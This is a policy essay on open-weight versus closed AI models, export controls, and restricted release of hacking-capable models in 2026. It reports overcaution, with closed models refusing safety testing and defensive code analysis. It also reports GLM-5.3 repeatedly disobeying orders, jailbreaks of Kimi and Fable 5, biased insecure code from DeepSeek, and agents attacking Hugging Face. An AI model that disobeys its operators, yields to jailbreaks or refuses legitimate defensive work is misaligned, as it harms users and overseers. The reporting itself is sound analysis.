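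Hosting companies narrow the difference, because a host that installs a correction fixes the model for all its customers. Tse and colleagues see hosts and download sites as among the main remaining places to check who is using an open model and for what. Someone who wants to avoid these checks can still run a private copy on a rented server.

The closed developer's advantages help only if it chooses to use them. It could correct the login fault overnight and tell nobody. If the programmer in Lisbon then repeated her request, she would get a safe page and have no way to prove that anything had been wrong. The owners of the 3,000 unsafe pages would not know about the problem. With open weights, anyone who has kept the original file can repeat her test, and researchers can compare the old and new versions to see whether the repair worked.

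A closed model's safeguards can also obstruct outsiders who want to measure its dangers. When the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the model refused none of the hacking or biology tasks. But Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Those refusals suggest that ordinary users would have trouble misusing the model, but they also kept SaferAI from measuring what it could do if someone bypassed its safeguards.

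Supporters of open models often compare them with Linux, a free operating system that a large community examines and repairs. The comparison makes open weights look somewhat easier to repair than they are. A programmer who notices a fault in Linux can usually find the faulty line and rewrite it. A model's weights contain no such line, so repairing them means training the model further and then testing whether the training damaged anything else. A well-equipped laboratory can do this, but the programmer in Lisbon probably could not. She could more easily add a separate program that checks every login page before she uses it, and she could do that with a closed model too.

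Outsiders who find a fault may also get no answer. The security company Mindgard got an older Moonshot model, Kimi 2.6, to give out dangerous information despite its restrictions. Mindgard told Moonshot but had not heard back when CBS News reported the story, and Moonshot did not answer CBS News either. Like the American nuclear industry before Three Mile Island, Moonshot did not have to respond to outsiders who found a fault.

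### Z.ai's framework with Concordia AI

Z.ai set out its own view of open releases in November 2026, in the framework it wrote with Concordia AI. The document, by Tse and colleagues, covers only open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach the best that exist. It asks developers to judge four things together before they publish the weights:

- **Deployment environment.** Where will people run the model, and what rules and oversight will apply there?
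- **Threat source.** Who or what might cause harm, from a criminal group to an honest mistake?
- **Enabling capability.** What harmful tasks could the model make possible?
- **Societal resilience.** How well could society withstand the harm and recover from it?

A release crosses the threshold if it creates more risk than society can absorb. The environment, the threats and the model's abilities determine the risk, and resilience determines how much society can absorb. Tse and colleagues offer no formula and want developers to make an overall judgement.

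They recommend stricter thresholds for open models than for closed ones, because an open developer gives up the ability to screen requests and ban users. A level of hacking skill that is acceptable in a closed model may therefore be too dangerous in an open one. Developers should also test how dangerous the model could become if altered, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

The result places a model in one of three zones. A developer may publish a green model in full, with ordinary precautions. The developer should restrict access to a yellow model or release it in stages, and should not publish a red model until the risk has been reduced. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, because security partners tested it before the public could download it.

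The example also shows a weakness of staged release, which controls risk only while it lasts. In this case it ended in a full release of the weights, and Anthropic's results suggest that the safeguards that remained were poor. The framework warns that developers should expect such safeguards to fail, so under its rules, publishing GLM-5.3 would be justified only if the model was judged acceptably safe even without them.

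Resilience is also difficult to apply. Tse and colleagues write that the same model may be acceptable for one society but not for another. A bank with a large security team can install updates within hours, while a small hospital may run ten-year-old software. A publicly released model can affect both, so the developer would have to judge the risk to the least protected people it could harm, which the framework does not require.

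The framework is voluntary, and each developer places its own model in a zone, but it calls for outside auditors to have full access to the weights before release. It leaves open who should be responsible when someone alters an open model and uses it to cause harm. Whether governments should license or ban open weights is a separate dispute.

Tse and colleagues leave *loss of control*, the danger that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it, off their list of dangers. They found no substantial evidence that open weights make this danger worse than closed release does, and they promise to add it if evidence appears. Their claim about the evidence is reasonable, although Z.ai has a commercial reason to prefer a shorter list. The most serious such incident in 2026, an attack on the Hugging Face website, involved agents OpenAI was running on its own closed system.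 Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly copied code from memory after explicit orders not to. This is a reason for caution about the model, but it is not evidence that open weights caused the behaviour.

Still, lack of evidence is a weak reason to leave the danger out altogether. A closed developer can shut down the servers its agents run on if they misbehave, but Z.ai could not stop any agents running on thousands of private copies of an open model. Elsewhere in the framework, uncertainty is a reason for stricter limits, and it is at least as strong a reason here.

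## The American dispute of 2026 over restricting open-weight models

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a week, American officials threatened sanctions against Chinese developers, and reporters wrote that the Trump administration might ban Chinese models. Dozens of technology companies then signed a letter defending open weights, and Anthropic published its own statement.

Much of the argument was about "a ban", but people used the word loosely. There were four separate ideas, and a person could support any of them without the others:

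| Idea | Who supported it in 2026 | Furthest step so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Forbid American developers to publish weights** | Apparently no federal official, at least formally | None |
| **Stop Americans from using Chinese models** | The Treasury secretary threatened sanctions in July; two House chairmen urged partial bans in November | An October order keeps DeepSeek out of federal civilian systems |
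| **Test capable models before release** | Anthropic, in July | No federal law requires it |
| **Support American open models** | The letter's signatories in July, the Open Source Initiative in September, the House chairmen in November | A House committee passed a bill in September |

Defenders of open models had some reason to fear a ban on publishing weights. In Mint's *To beat China, embrace open-source AI*, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz complains that a California bill, SB 1047, would have made developers monitor and control what other people did with their open models. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. That year a federal agency concluded that the marginal risks of open models did not justify restrictions, but it was judging much weaker models than Kimi K3.

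Officials took more interest in Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). The listing would have required American companies to get a licence to use the developers' models. On 21 July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation, which he called theft. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios soon accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

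Bessent also wanted Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones. But the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out.

### The July letter

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights let more people use AI, create competition, and save customers from depending on one supplier. They conceded that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they opposed prohibition, saying that people who defend computer systems need models as good as the attackers' and that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

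The signatories asked the government to pay for computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They defended distillation as a common technique but accepted that targeted laws should deal with unlawful copying of closed models.

The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. This holds only for models they had built themselves, because Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models.

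Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. Amazon joined too, and by 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), but Anthropic had not.

Two days before the letter appeared, Axios described OpenAI and Anthropic as allies in warning officials about powerful open models. OpenAI's signature was less of a reversal than it looked, because its spokesperson had already said that Chinese progress was not a reason to oppose openness, and a company that opposes "premature" restrictions can still support later ones.

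### Anthropic's statement and its critics

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company statement published on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. He argued that open weights hardly matter to that danger because the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army.

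He also feared that people would use AI for cyberattacks and biological attacks. Here he thought open weights could be riskier than closed ones, but he did not think a ban on their use by American businesses would help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He asked for three other measures:

- **Chips.** The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
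- **Distillation.** It should crack down on "industrial-scale" operations that train models on the answers of American ones.
- **Testing.** Developers of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to test them for dangerous abilities before release.

Mike Masnick replied in the technology blog Techdirt (2026) that Anthropic opposed a ban while asking the government to remove the conditions that make good open models possible. He argued that if tests catch dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. He also thought compulsory testing could become paperwork that only the largest companies could afford. And he doubted the accusation against Moonshot, because people he had spoken to did not see how it could have distilled Fable 5 in the short time that model had been available.

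In his argument about distillation, Masnick overlooks Amodei's main fear. A test before release would do nothing about a distilled model that the Chinese military kept for itself. But Masnick is right that if the crackdown worked, the cheap models many American companies use would improve more slowly, whatever Anthropic's motive.

Amodei partly answered the objection about the cost of testing by proposing to exempt less capable models, including those from universities and start-ups. The exemption would not help a medium-sized company that wanted to publish a near-frontier model, which is probably the kind of competitor Anthropic has most reason to fear.

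### What each company has to gain

| Company | Position | How it could earn money from that position |
|---|---|---|
| **Nvidia** | Signed first | It sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model, so more developers mean more customers |
| **Microsoft** | Signed first | It rents out computers and hosts other companies' open models |
| **Meta** | Signed first | It earns its money from advertising, and outside developers can improve its models for free |
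| **Hugging Face** | Signed first | Its business depends on people sharing and downloading models |
| **Google and Amazon** | Signed later | Google sells closed models, but both companies also rent out computers that run open ones |
| **OpenAI** | Signed later; wants a national framework and opposes unauthorised distillation | It can win customers with gpt-oss while rules on distillation protect its closed models |
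| **Anthropic** | Did not sign; wants targeted controls | It sells only closed models, and the controls would weaken cheaper rivals |

Some of the letter's other signatories were customers of Chinese developers. DoorDash, a food delivery company, told Congress that it had approved several families of Chinese models for its own use. SpaceX signed too, and in August it bought the company behind Cursor, a programming tool whose own model was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

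Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) said that only Anthropic was defending a business model that Google and OpenAI also depended on. A company's financial interest in an argument is no reason to dismiss it, but it helps to notice where the company argues against that interest. Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese models that, as he admitted, would have protected American AI companies from competition. The letter contains no comparable sacrifice by Nvidia and does not mention export controls on chips, the restriction that would cost Nvidia most.

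### Concentration and misuse

The strongest evidence for the letter's warning about concentrated power came that June, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Customers abroad learned that a decision in Washington could cut off their access to a closed model. The Next Web notes that Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after Fable 5 went offline and cited the shutdown as proof that American models were unreliable.

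Developers of closed models can also use their control against competitors. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu (2026) complain that Anthropic made its best model less capable when people used it to improve another developer's model. They call open weights the only counterweight to Anthropic and OpenAI. This is an exaggeration, because those two companies also compete with each other and with Google.

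If dangerous skills appeared only in models far better than most customers need, developers could publish every model below that level, and both sides could get much of what they want. This approach looks unlikely to work for long with hacking. GLM-5.3 was trained to find software flaws and became good at building exploits as a side effect, so a model that can compete with Claude at programming may also be useful to a criminal.

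Compromise is easier on biology, because a model trained without hazardous biological data can still write software or summarise contracts. The case for restricting a model therefore depends on which dangerous skill it has, and a single rule for all open-weight models would not account for that.

### Defenders and attackers

The signatories believe that wide access helps defenders, because many teams can look for flaws and repair them. Their best example is the attack on Hugging Face in July. Closed American models refused to analyse the attacker's code, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to review more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Nvidia then launched a 37-member alliance to promote open tools for defence.

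The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, replies that equal access is not enough, because defenders need a better model than the attackers and need it first. In an invented example, a new model finds a serious flaw in a program that 1,000 organisations use. The program's maker publishes a fix at once, and 700 organisations install it within a week and 950 within a month. If attackers get the model on the same day as defenders, all 1,000 are exposed at the start and 300 are still exposed a week later. If defenders get it a month earlier and the flaw stays secret, only 50 are still exposed when attackers get it.

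The head start helps only defenders whom the developer admits, and Hugging Face could not get help from closed models when it needed it. A closed developer could address this by approving trusted defenders in advance, but those defenders would still need the developer's permission. An organisation that nobody thought to approve would be better off running an open-weight model on its own server.

Amodei rejected the letter's claim that openness generally helps defenders, using biology as his example. A capable model might help somebody quickly make a dangerous virus from easily obtained materials, whereas vaccines and treatments take years to develop and distribute. A software fix, by contrast, costs almost nothing to copy. So even if open models made computer networks safer, that would be little evidence that they help defend against pandemics. Amodei wanted tests to settle the matter, but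 tests can only measure what a model can do, and whether openness favors defenders also depends on how fast people can respond.

### National advantage and dependence

Both sides appealed to patriotism. Supporters of restrictions did not want American companies to rely on a rival power, while opponents warned that restrictions would leave China to supply the world's open models.

American companies already use Chinese models heavily. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. In August 2026, 60 per cent of the American traffic on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. OpenRouter attracts customers who shop around, so its data probably overstate the Chinese share of all AI use. But the data also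 omit companies that run downloaded models on their own machines.

In November, after a seven-month investigation, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a report on this dependence (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They compared Chinese models to telephone network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers had bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to pay to remove it.

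The comparison is only partly fair. A company that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it without the developer's help, as it could with an old copy of Llama, and needs the developer only for the next model. It can also usually change models faster than a carrier can replace its masts, although products built around the old model may make switching harder.

Chinese models may also have hidden faults. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, cites several tests. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned a subject such as Tibet, even if the subject was irrelevant to the task. In another study, three of four Chinese coding models wrote less secure code for users who said they worked for the US government. The institute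 admits that no public evidence shows the Chinese state planted a flaw. The pattern could also have come from the training data by accident.

CAISI's tests help separate the effect of a model's country of origin from the effect of its openness. DeepSeek's most secure model obeyed 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaking tricks, compared with 8 per cent for American models. But OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as any DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's vulnerability to hijacking came from how it built its models, so more resistant open models are possible.

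Uren thinks the House committees were vague about the security risks and that any AI system may have faults that are hard to detect. He is more worried that American open models are not good enough to compete. Hedlin (2026) draws a similar conclusion in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* and wants safer American open models to become a national priority. If companies choose Chinese models for their price and quality, a better American model would reduce dependence on Chinese models without forcing anybody to switch.

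### Enforcement after the weights are abroad

None of the proposed restrictions would delete copies of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 already on servers in other countries. The restrictions differ in what the U.S. government could still control.

| Restriction | What the government could still enforce | Effect on lawful users |
|---|---|---|
| **Ban on publishing weights** | It could stop American developers, while foreign ones carried on | They would lose new American open models and have more reason to choose Chinese ones |
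| **Ban on using Chinese models** | It could check its own agencies and contractors, but not easily private servers | They would pay more and might have to rebuild products; researchers would lose models they can examine |
| **Sanctions on developers** | It could block payments and hosted services | They might be unable to get licences or support |
| **Testing before release** | It could hold back new American models; foreign developers would have to cooperate | They would wait longer for new models |
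| **Crackdown on distillation** | It could punish companies it can identify and reach | Legitimate developers might avoid a useful technique for fear of being sued |
| **Chip controls** | It could slow the training of later models | They would have fewer cheap open models to choose from |

A ban on using Chinese models would be particularly hard to enforce against private companies. An insurance company in Ohio could fine-tune Kimi K3 to sort claims, rename it and run it on its own machines. No requests would go to China, and customers would not see which model was used. An inspector would need access to the company's servers and a reliable way to recognise the altered model. The insurer would probably obey the law anyway, but a criminal gang with the same model would not.

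Such a ban would therefore mostly affect people who had no intention of doing harm, which makes it a poor way to reduce cyberattacks. The ban is acceptable if the aim is to protect sensitive systems from hidden flaws, because a defence ministry or a power station is safer without a suspect model even if criminals still have it.

Amodei wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China would have to take part. He thought China might cooperate on biological weapons because it would also suffer in a pandemic. According to The Next Web (2026), he conceded that preventing distillation was "challenging" because a company can often identify the accounts responsible only after they have copied a great deal.

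### Release in tiers

One compromise is to set stricter conditions for more dangerous models, as Z.ai and Concordia AI do with their three zones. Amodei's plan to test only highly capable models has a similar structure. Most universities and small companies would notice little change, because few of them build models near the frontier.

The hardest part is deciding where each tier begins. A rule that sorted models by size or stated purpose would have missed the change between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which share a base. Testers would also have to account for skills added later by fine-tuning.

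Foreign releases also complicate regulation. If regulators judge a model by its marginal risk, an American developer can point out that its model would add little risk because an equally dangerous Chinese one is already available. The least careful developer in the world would then effectively set the limit for everyone. If regulators instead ignore what is already available, they may keep an American model closed while criminals and customers use the Chinese one. A tiered system could avoid this choice only if the main countries agreed on the tiers.

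### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

The Manhattan Institute proposes a bargain between Congress and the leading American developers. The developers want to work together against security threats and distillation, but antitrust law limits agreements between rivals. Congress would give them a *safe harbor*, legal protection from antitrust claims over this cooperation. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, provided that the models passed independent risk tests.

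The schedule matters because American releases have been irregular, and a business cannot plan around a model that may never get a successor. The bargain would also leave the newest models closed. The Manhattan Institute admits the open models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and of little use to anyone trying to copy the developers' secrets. It believes such models exist, but only in a narrow range.

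The period in which a model is old enough to give away but still good enough to compete may be very short. If open models are four to seven months behind closed ones at ordinary work, as they are at hacking, a company that opened each model a year after launch would always be offering a model five to eight months behind the best free Chinese one. To compete, it would have to release each model within about half a year, when the model might still be earning good money.

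Developers might also meet the schedule by publishing a weak model, so somebody would have to define "capable" and keep raising the standard. If failing the risk tests let a lab keep a model closed, the lab would also have little reason to make it safe enough to publish. Congress could prevent this by withdrawing the safe harbor after repeated failures.

Companies given legal protection to discuss common threats could also discuss prices or agree to deny a competitor access. A law could limit them to exchanging information about attacks, with a regulator present. Without such limits, a policy meant to spread power might help a few companies keep it.

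### Control through computing hardware

The remaining compromise leaves published models unrestricted and controls the chips needed to train new ones. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. As with nuclear material, a government can require a licence for each sale, ask who the buyer is, and stop further sales if the chips turn up somewhere else.

Hardware controls are much better at slowing training than at preventing use. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, but a single data-centre server can run Kimi K3. A gang can rent such a server for a few hours, and a rule strict enough to stop it would burden every hospital and start-up that rents one.

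Smuggling is one way around the controls, and a Chinese developer has also been able to rent restricted chips in a data centre abroad. Distillation is another, because it reduces the computing power needed to build a good model. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe how slowly officials dealt with Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore. Commerce agents spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department did not put the company on the Entity List until 23 November 2026.

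Political decisions can also undo the controls. After lobbying by Nvidia, the administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 officials had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. A policy that depends on licences from a few officials also concentrates power in the government and in companies with enough influence to get an exception.

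### Federal action by December 2026

The House Energy and Commerce Committee passed the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 1 September, the date given in *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to promote American open models and publicise the risks of those from "foreign adversaries". The department would also publish comparisons of the models' cost, performance and use, according to the office of the bill's sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans. The bill would not ban anything. Global Times accused the bill's drafters of double standards for praising openness while warning people away from Chinese models.

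The full House does not appear to have voted on the bill. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it then, when Democrats will control both chambers.

The October order covers only DeepSeek and only federal civilian systems. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the House chairmen want to extend it to all Chinese models and to federal contractors, and to remove Chinese models from sensitive work in critical infrastructure. The investigation has already influenced at least one company, Cursor, which told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

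The chairmen also recommended a national programme for American open models, with public computing power and government customers. Its most contentious part would give developers of open models lawful access to closed American models for training. This would allow American developers to distil models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which want the government to stop unauthorised distillation.

The government has gone furthest in restricting chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips abroad. Members of both parties want to add tighter export controls to the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

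## Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra: powerful capabilities for selected users

While American politicians argued about open weights, Anthropic and OpenAI were already limiting who could use their best closed models for hacking. This practice is called *restricted release*: a developer gives only selected users access to a model or some of its capabilities, under conditions. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview this way in April 2026, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-6 Astra in September. Between the two releases, the US government briefly took away Anthropic's power to choose its users.

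### How restricted release works

A developer can restrict a skill without withholding the whole model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is on general sale, with safeguards that block or limit risky requests in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has fewer of these safeguards and is available only to vetted users.

Anthropic chose the first Mythos users itself. Since October 2026 people who work in computer security have been able to apply, under rules published in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

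| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permitted work** | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, checking whether a flaw is real | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids and bank transfers |
| **Who may apply** | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| **Main evidence** | Proof of identity and a description of the work | A record of security testing, plus background checks on staff | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that the Red Team tier blocks |
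| **Maximum users** | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| **Target for a decision** | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are running late | None; the US government takes part in each review |

An individual must show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent example of its work. Some uses remain forbidden at every level of approval, including extortion and attacks that cause physical damage. By default, Anthropic records what approved users ask, and it can narrow or withdraw their access if it sees them break its policies.

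In OpenAI's Daybreak programme, the Blue tier gives approved defenders the company's general models with fewer filters, and the Red tier adds models trained specially for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as writing a chain of exploits. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5 per cent of these requests for an ordinary user and only 2 per cent for a Blue user. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red users could get, complied with 95 per cent.

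A developer can also let people benefit from a model without giving them direct access to it. Since August, large business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their own code for flaws and suggest fixes. They receive a list of both but cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk than direct access. That is probably true, although an attacker who has somebody else's code could still use a list of its flaws.

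### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on sale. It claimed that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser (discussed in Willison, 2026). This skill came with a general improvement in writing and understanding code, as Anthropic had not built the model for hacking.

The most striking result came from Anthropic's own test comparing Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's February model. Given the same instructions, Opus 4.6 produced 2 working Firefox exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181, according to the news site Skila AI. The site gets the launch date wrong and is not the best authority for these figures. The totals may also include multiple exploits of the same flaw.

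Anthropic gave the model to a group it called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. All 11 were American. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover their use.

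On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including many more from power, water and health care. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that they included Samsung and NATO. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) comes closest to stating a criterion for selection. According to the announcement, a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, but the announcement does not list them, so an organisation that was left out could not have worked out why.

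Access then widened considerably. Independent researchers and volunteers who maintain free software can now apply for a Mythos model, and the price has fallen from $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads) for Mythos Preview to $8 for Mythos 5.2. But Anthropic didn't say, when announcing each step, how many applicants it had rejected, how many accounts it had closed or how much misuse it had detected. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the screening worked as well for a large group as for the first 50.

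### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking skills in Astra, a model still in development. "Critical" is the top level in the company's safety policy. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

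By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the definition, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests. Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of building exploits from known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI assembled 20 newer ones. Astra did far better on them than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took over the computer running it. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

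These are strong results, especially the unreported flaws. But OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the tests and then decided who could have the model.

OpenAI released Astra in two versions at once. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in the Daybreak programme got the model first, on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT customers and software developers to follow within days. Their version lacked the most advanced security skills, which only a small group of "alpha testers" received. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that this group included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the companies.

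OpenAI monitors how Astra is used as well as who uses it. When the company tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, the model refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra does not refuse every such request, separate programs also screen requests, and OpenAI places stricter limits on accounts that look risky. Another monitor checks whether the model is exceeding its instructions. It can pause a task in ChatGPT until the user has reviewed it, or stop a task requested through the API. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

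OpenAI widened access again on 5 November, when it launched *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a security model, for Daybreak's Red tier. Fernholz reported in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that the programme had "thousands" of members by then. One member, Max Justicz, runs the technology side of a robotics start-up and looks for software flaws as a hobby. He said he had joined the Blue tier by uploading a photo of his driver's licence, and he thought OpenAI had recently made the tier worse at finding flaws.

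### What defenders repaired

Both companies publish large numbers of flaws found. Far fewer of these come with confirmation from the people who maintain the software:

| Model and software | Reported result | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Mythos Preview, partners' own code** | More than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June | Anthropic's total, from its partners' work |
| **GPT-5.6-Cyber, Chrome** | Two flaws that work together | Google, which issued a fix |
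| **GPT-5.6 Sol, code used in Ubuntu** | One flaw that could let an attacker take over a server | The Debian Project, which issued a fix |
| **GPT-6 Cyber, Linux kernel** | 948 potential flaws, with repairs prepared | OpenAI's count |
| **OpenAI's scan of Firefox** | 81 new flaws | OpenAI's count |

The two confirmed fixes are good evidence that early access can lead to repairs, but they came from models earlier than Astra. The much larger Mythos total is for flaws found, not flaws fixed. Anthropic acknowledges that the slow part is now checking reports, telling the maintainers and getting repairs installed. Spread over 50 partners, 10,000 flaws come to about 200 each. A partner whose staff could check and repair five a week would need 40 weeks.

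No one knows how many of these flaws the partners would have found anyway. Justicz's case at least suggests that the model made a difference. He had found a flaw in the same code years before. This time he asked the model to find one as bad or worse, and he had an answer in two hours. Without Daybreak, he might have found nothing, or he might have used an open-weight model.

### The order of 12 June

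Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners on 9 June. On the afternoon of 12 June, the government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. That night the company switched off both models for everyone.

The legal basis was export control, the power to require a licence before controlled technology goes abroad. American export rules can also treat sharing such technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, which would explain why the order applied to Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) names no statute and says the government cited "national security authorities" without giving details of its concern. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access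 to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not demanded a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order*, so it had to suspend Fable 5 for Americans too in order to comply. Otherwise, it would have had to collect proof of nationality from what the company described as hundreds of millions of people.

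The government had acted because of a reported jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards that would give it the skills of Mythos. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) says CNN learned that the report came from Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing launch partner. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had found only minor, known flaws. Anthropic also said other companies' public models could find these flaws without a jailbreak. Outsiders had not seen the evidence, and Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down. If its description was accurate, the same standard would have taken most leading models off the market.

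In late June the Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* describes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the company had agreed to work with the government on security for these and future models and to report any malicious use. The department kept the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

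That same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI said it did not think this should become the normal way to release a model. Its customers had even less basis for a challenge than Anthropic's, because a request has no legal text to contest.

### One switch for every user

A closed model can be changed or shut off centrally, and in June both Anthropic and the government used that control. Anthropic reportedly added a safeguard against the jailbreak before Fable 5 came back, and every user got the corrected version. The government cut off people who had done nothing wrong with a single letter to one company.

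The users had no part in the 18 days of negotiations between the government and Anthropic, and could not see the evidence being discussed. A programmer in Toronto whose software stopped working that Friday could complain to Anthropic, which agreed with her but could do nothing, and she had nobody to appeal to in Washington. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a quarrel over military uses of AI. Nothing public shows that the quarrel influenced the Commerce Department, but outsiders could not check without published reasons.

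### Time for defence

The best argument for restricted release is that it gives defenders a head start. In June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

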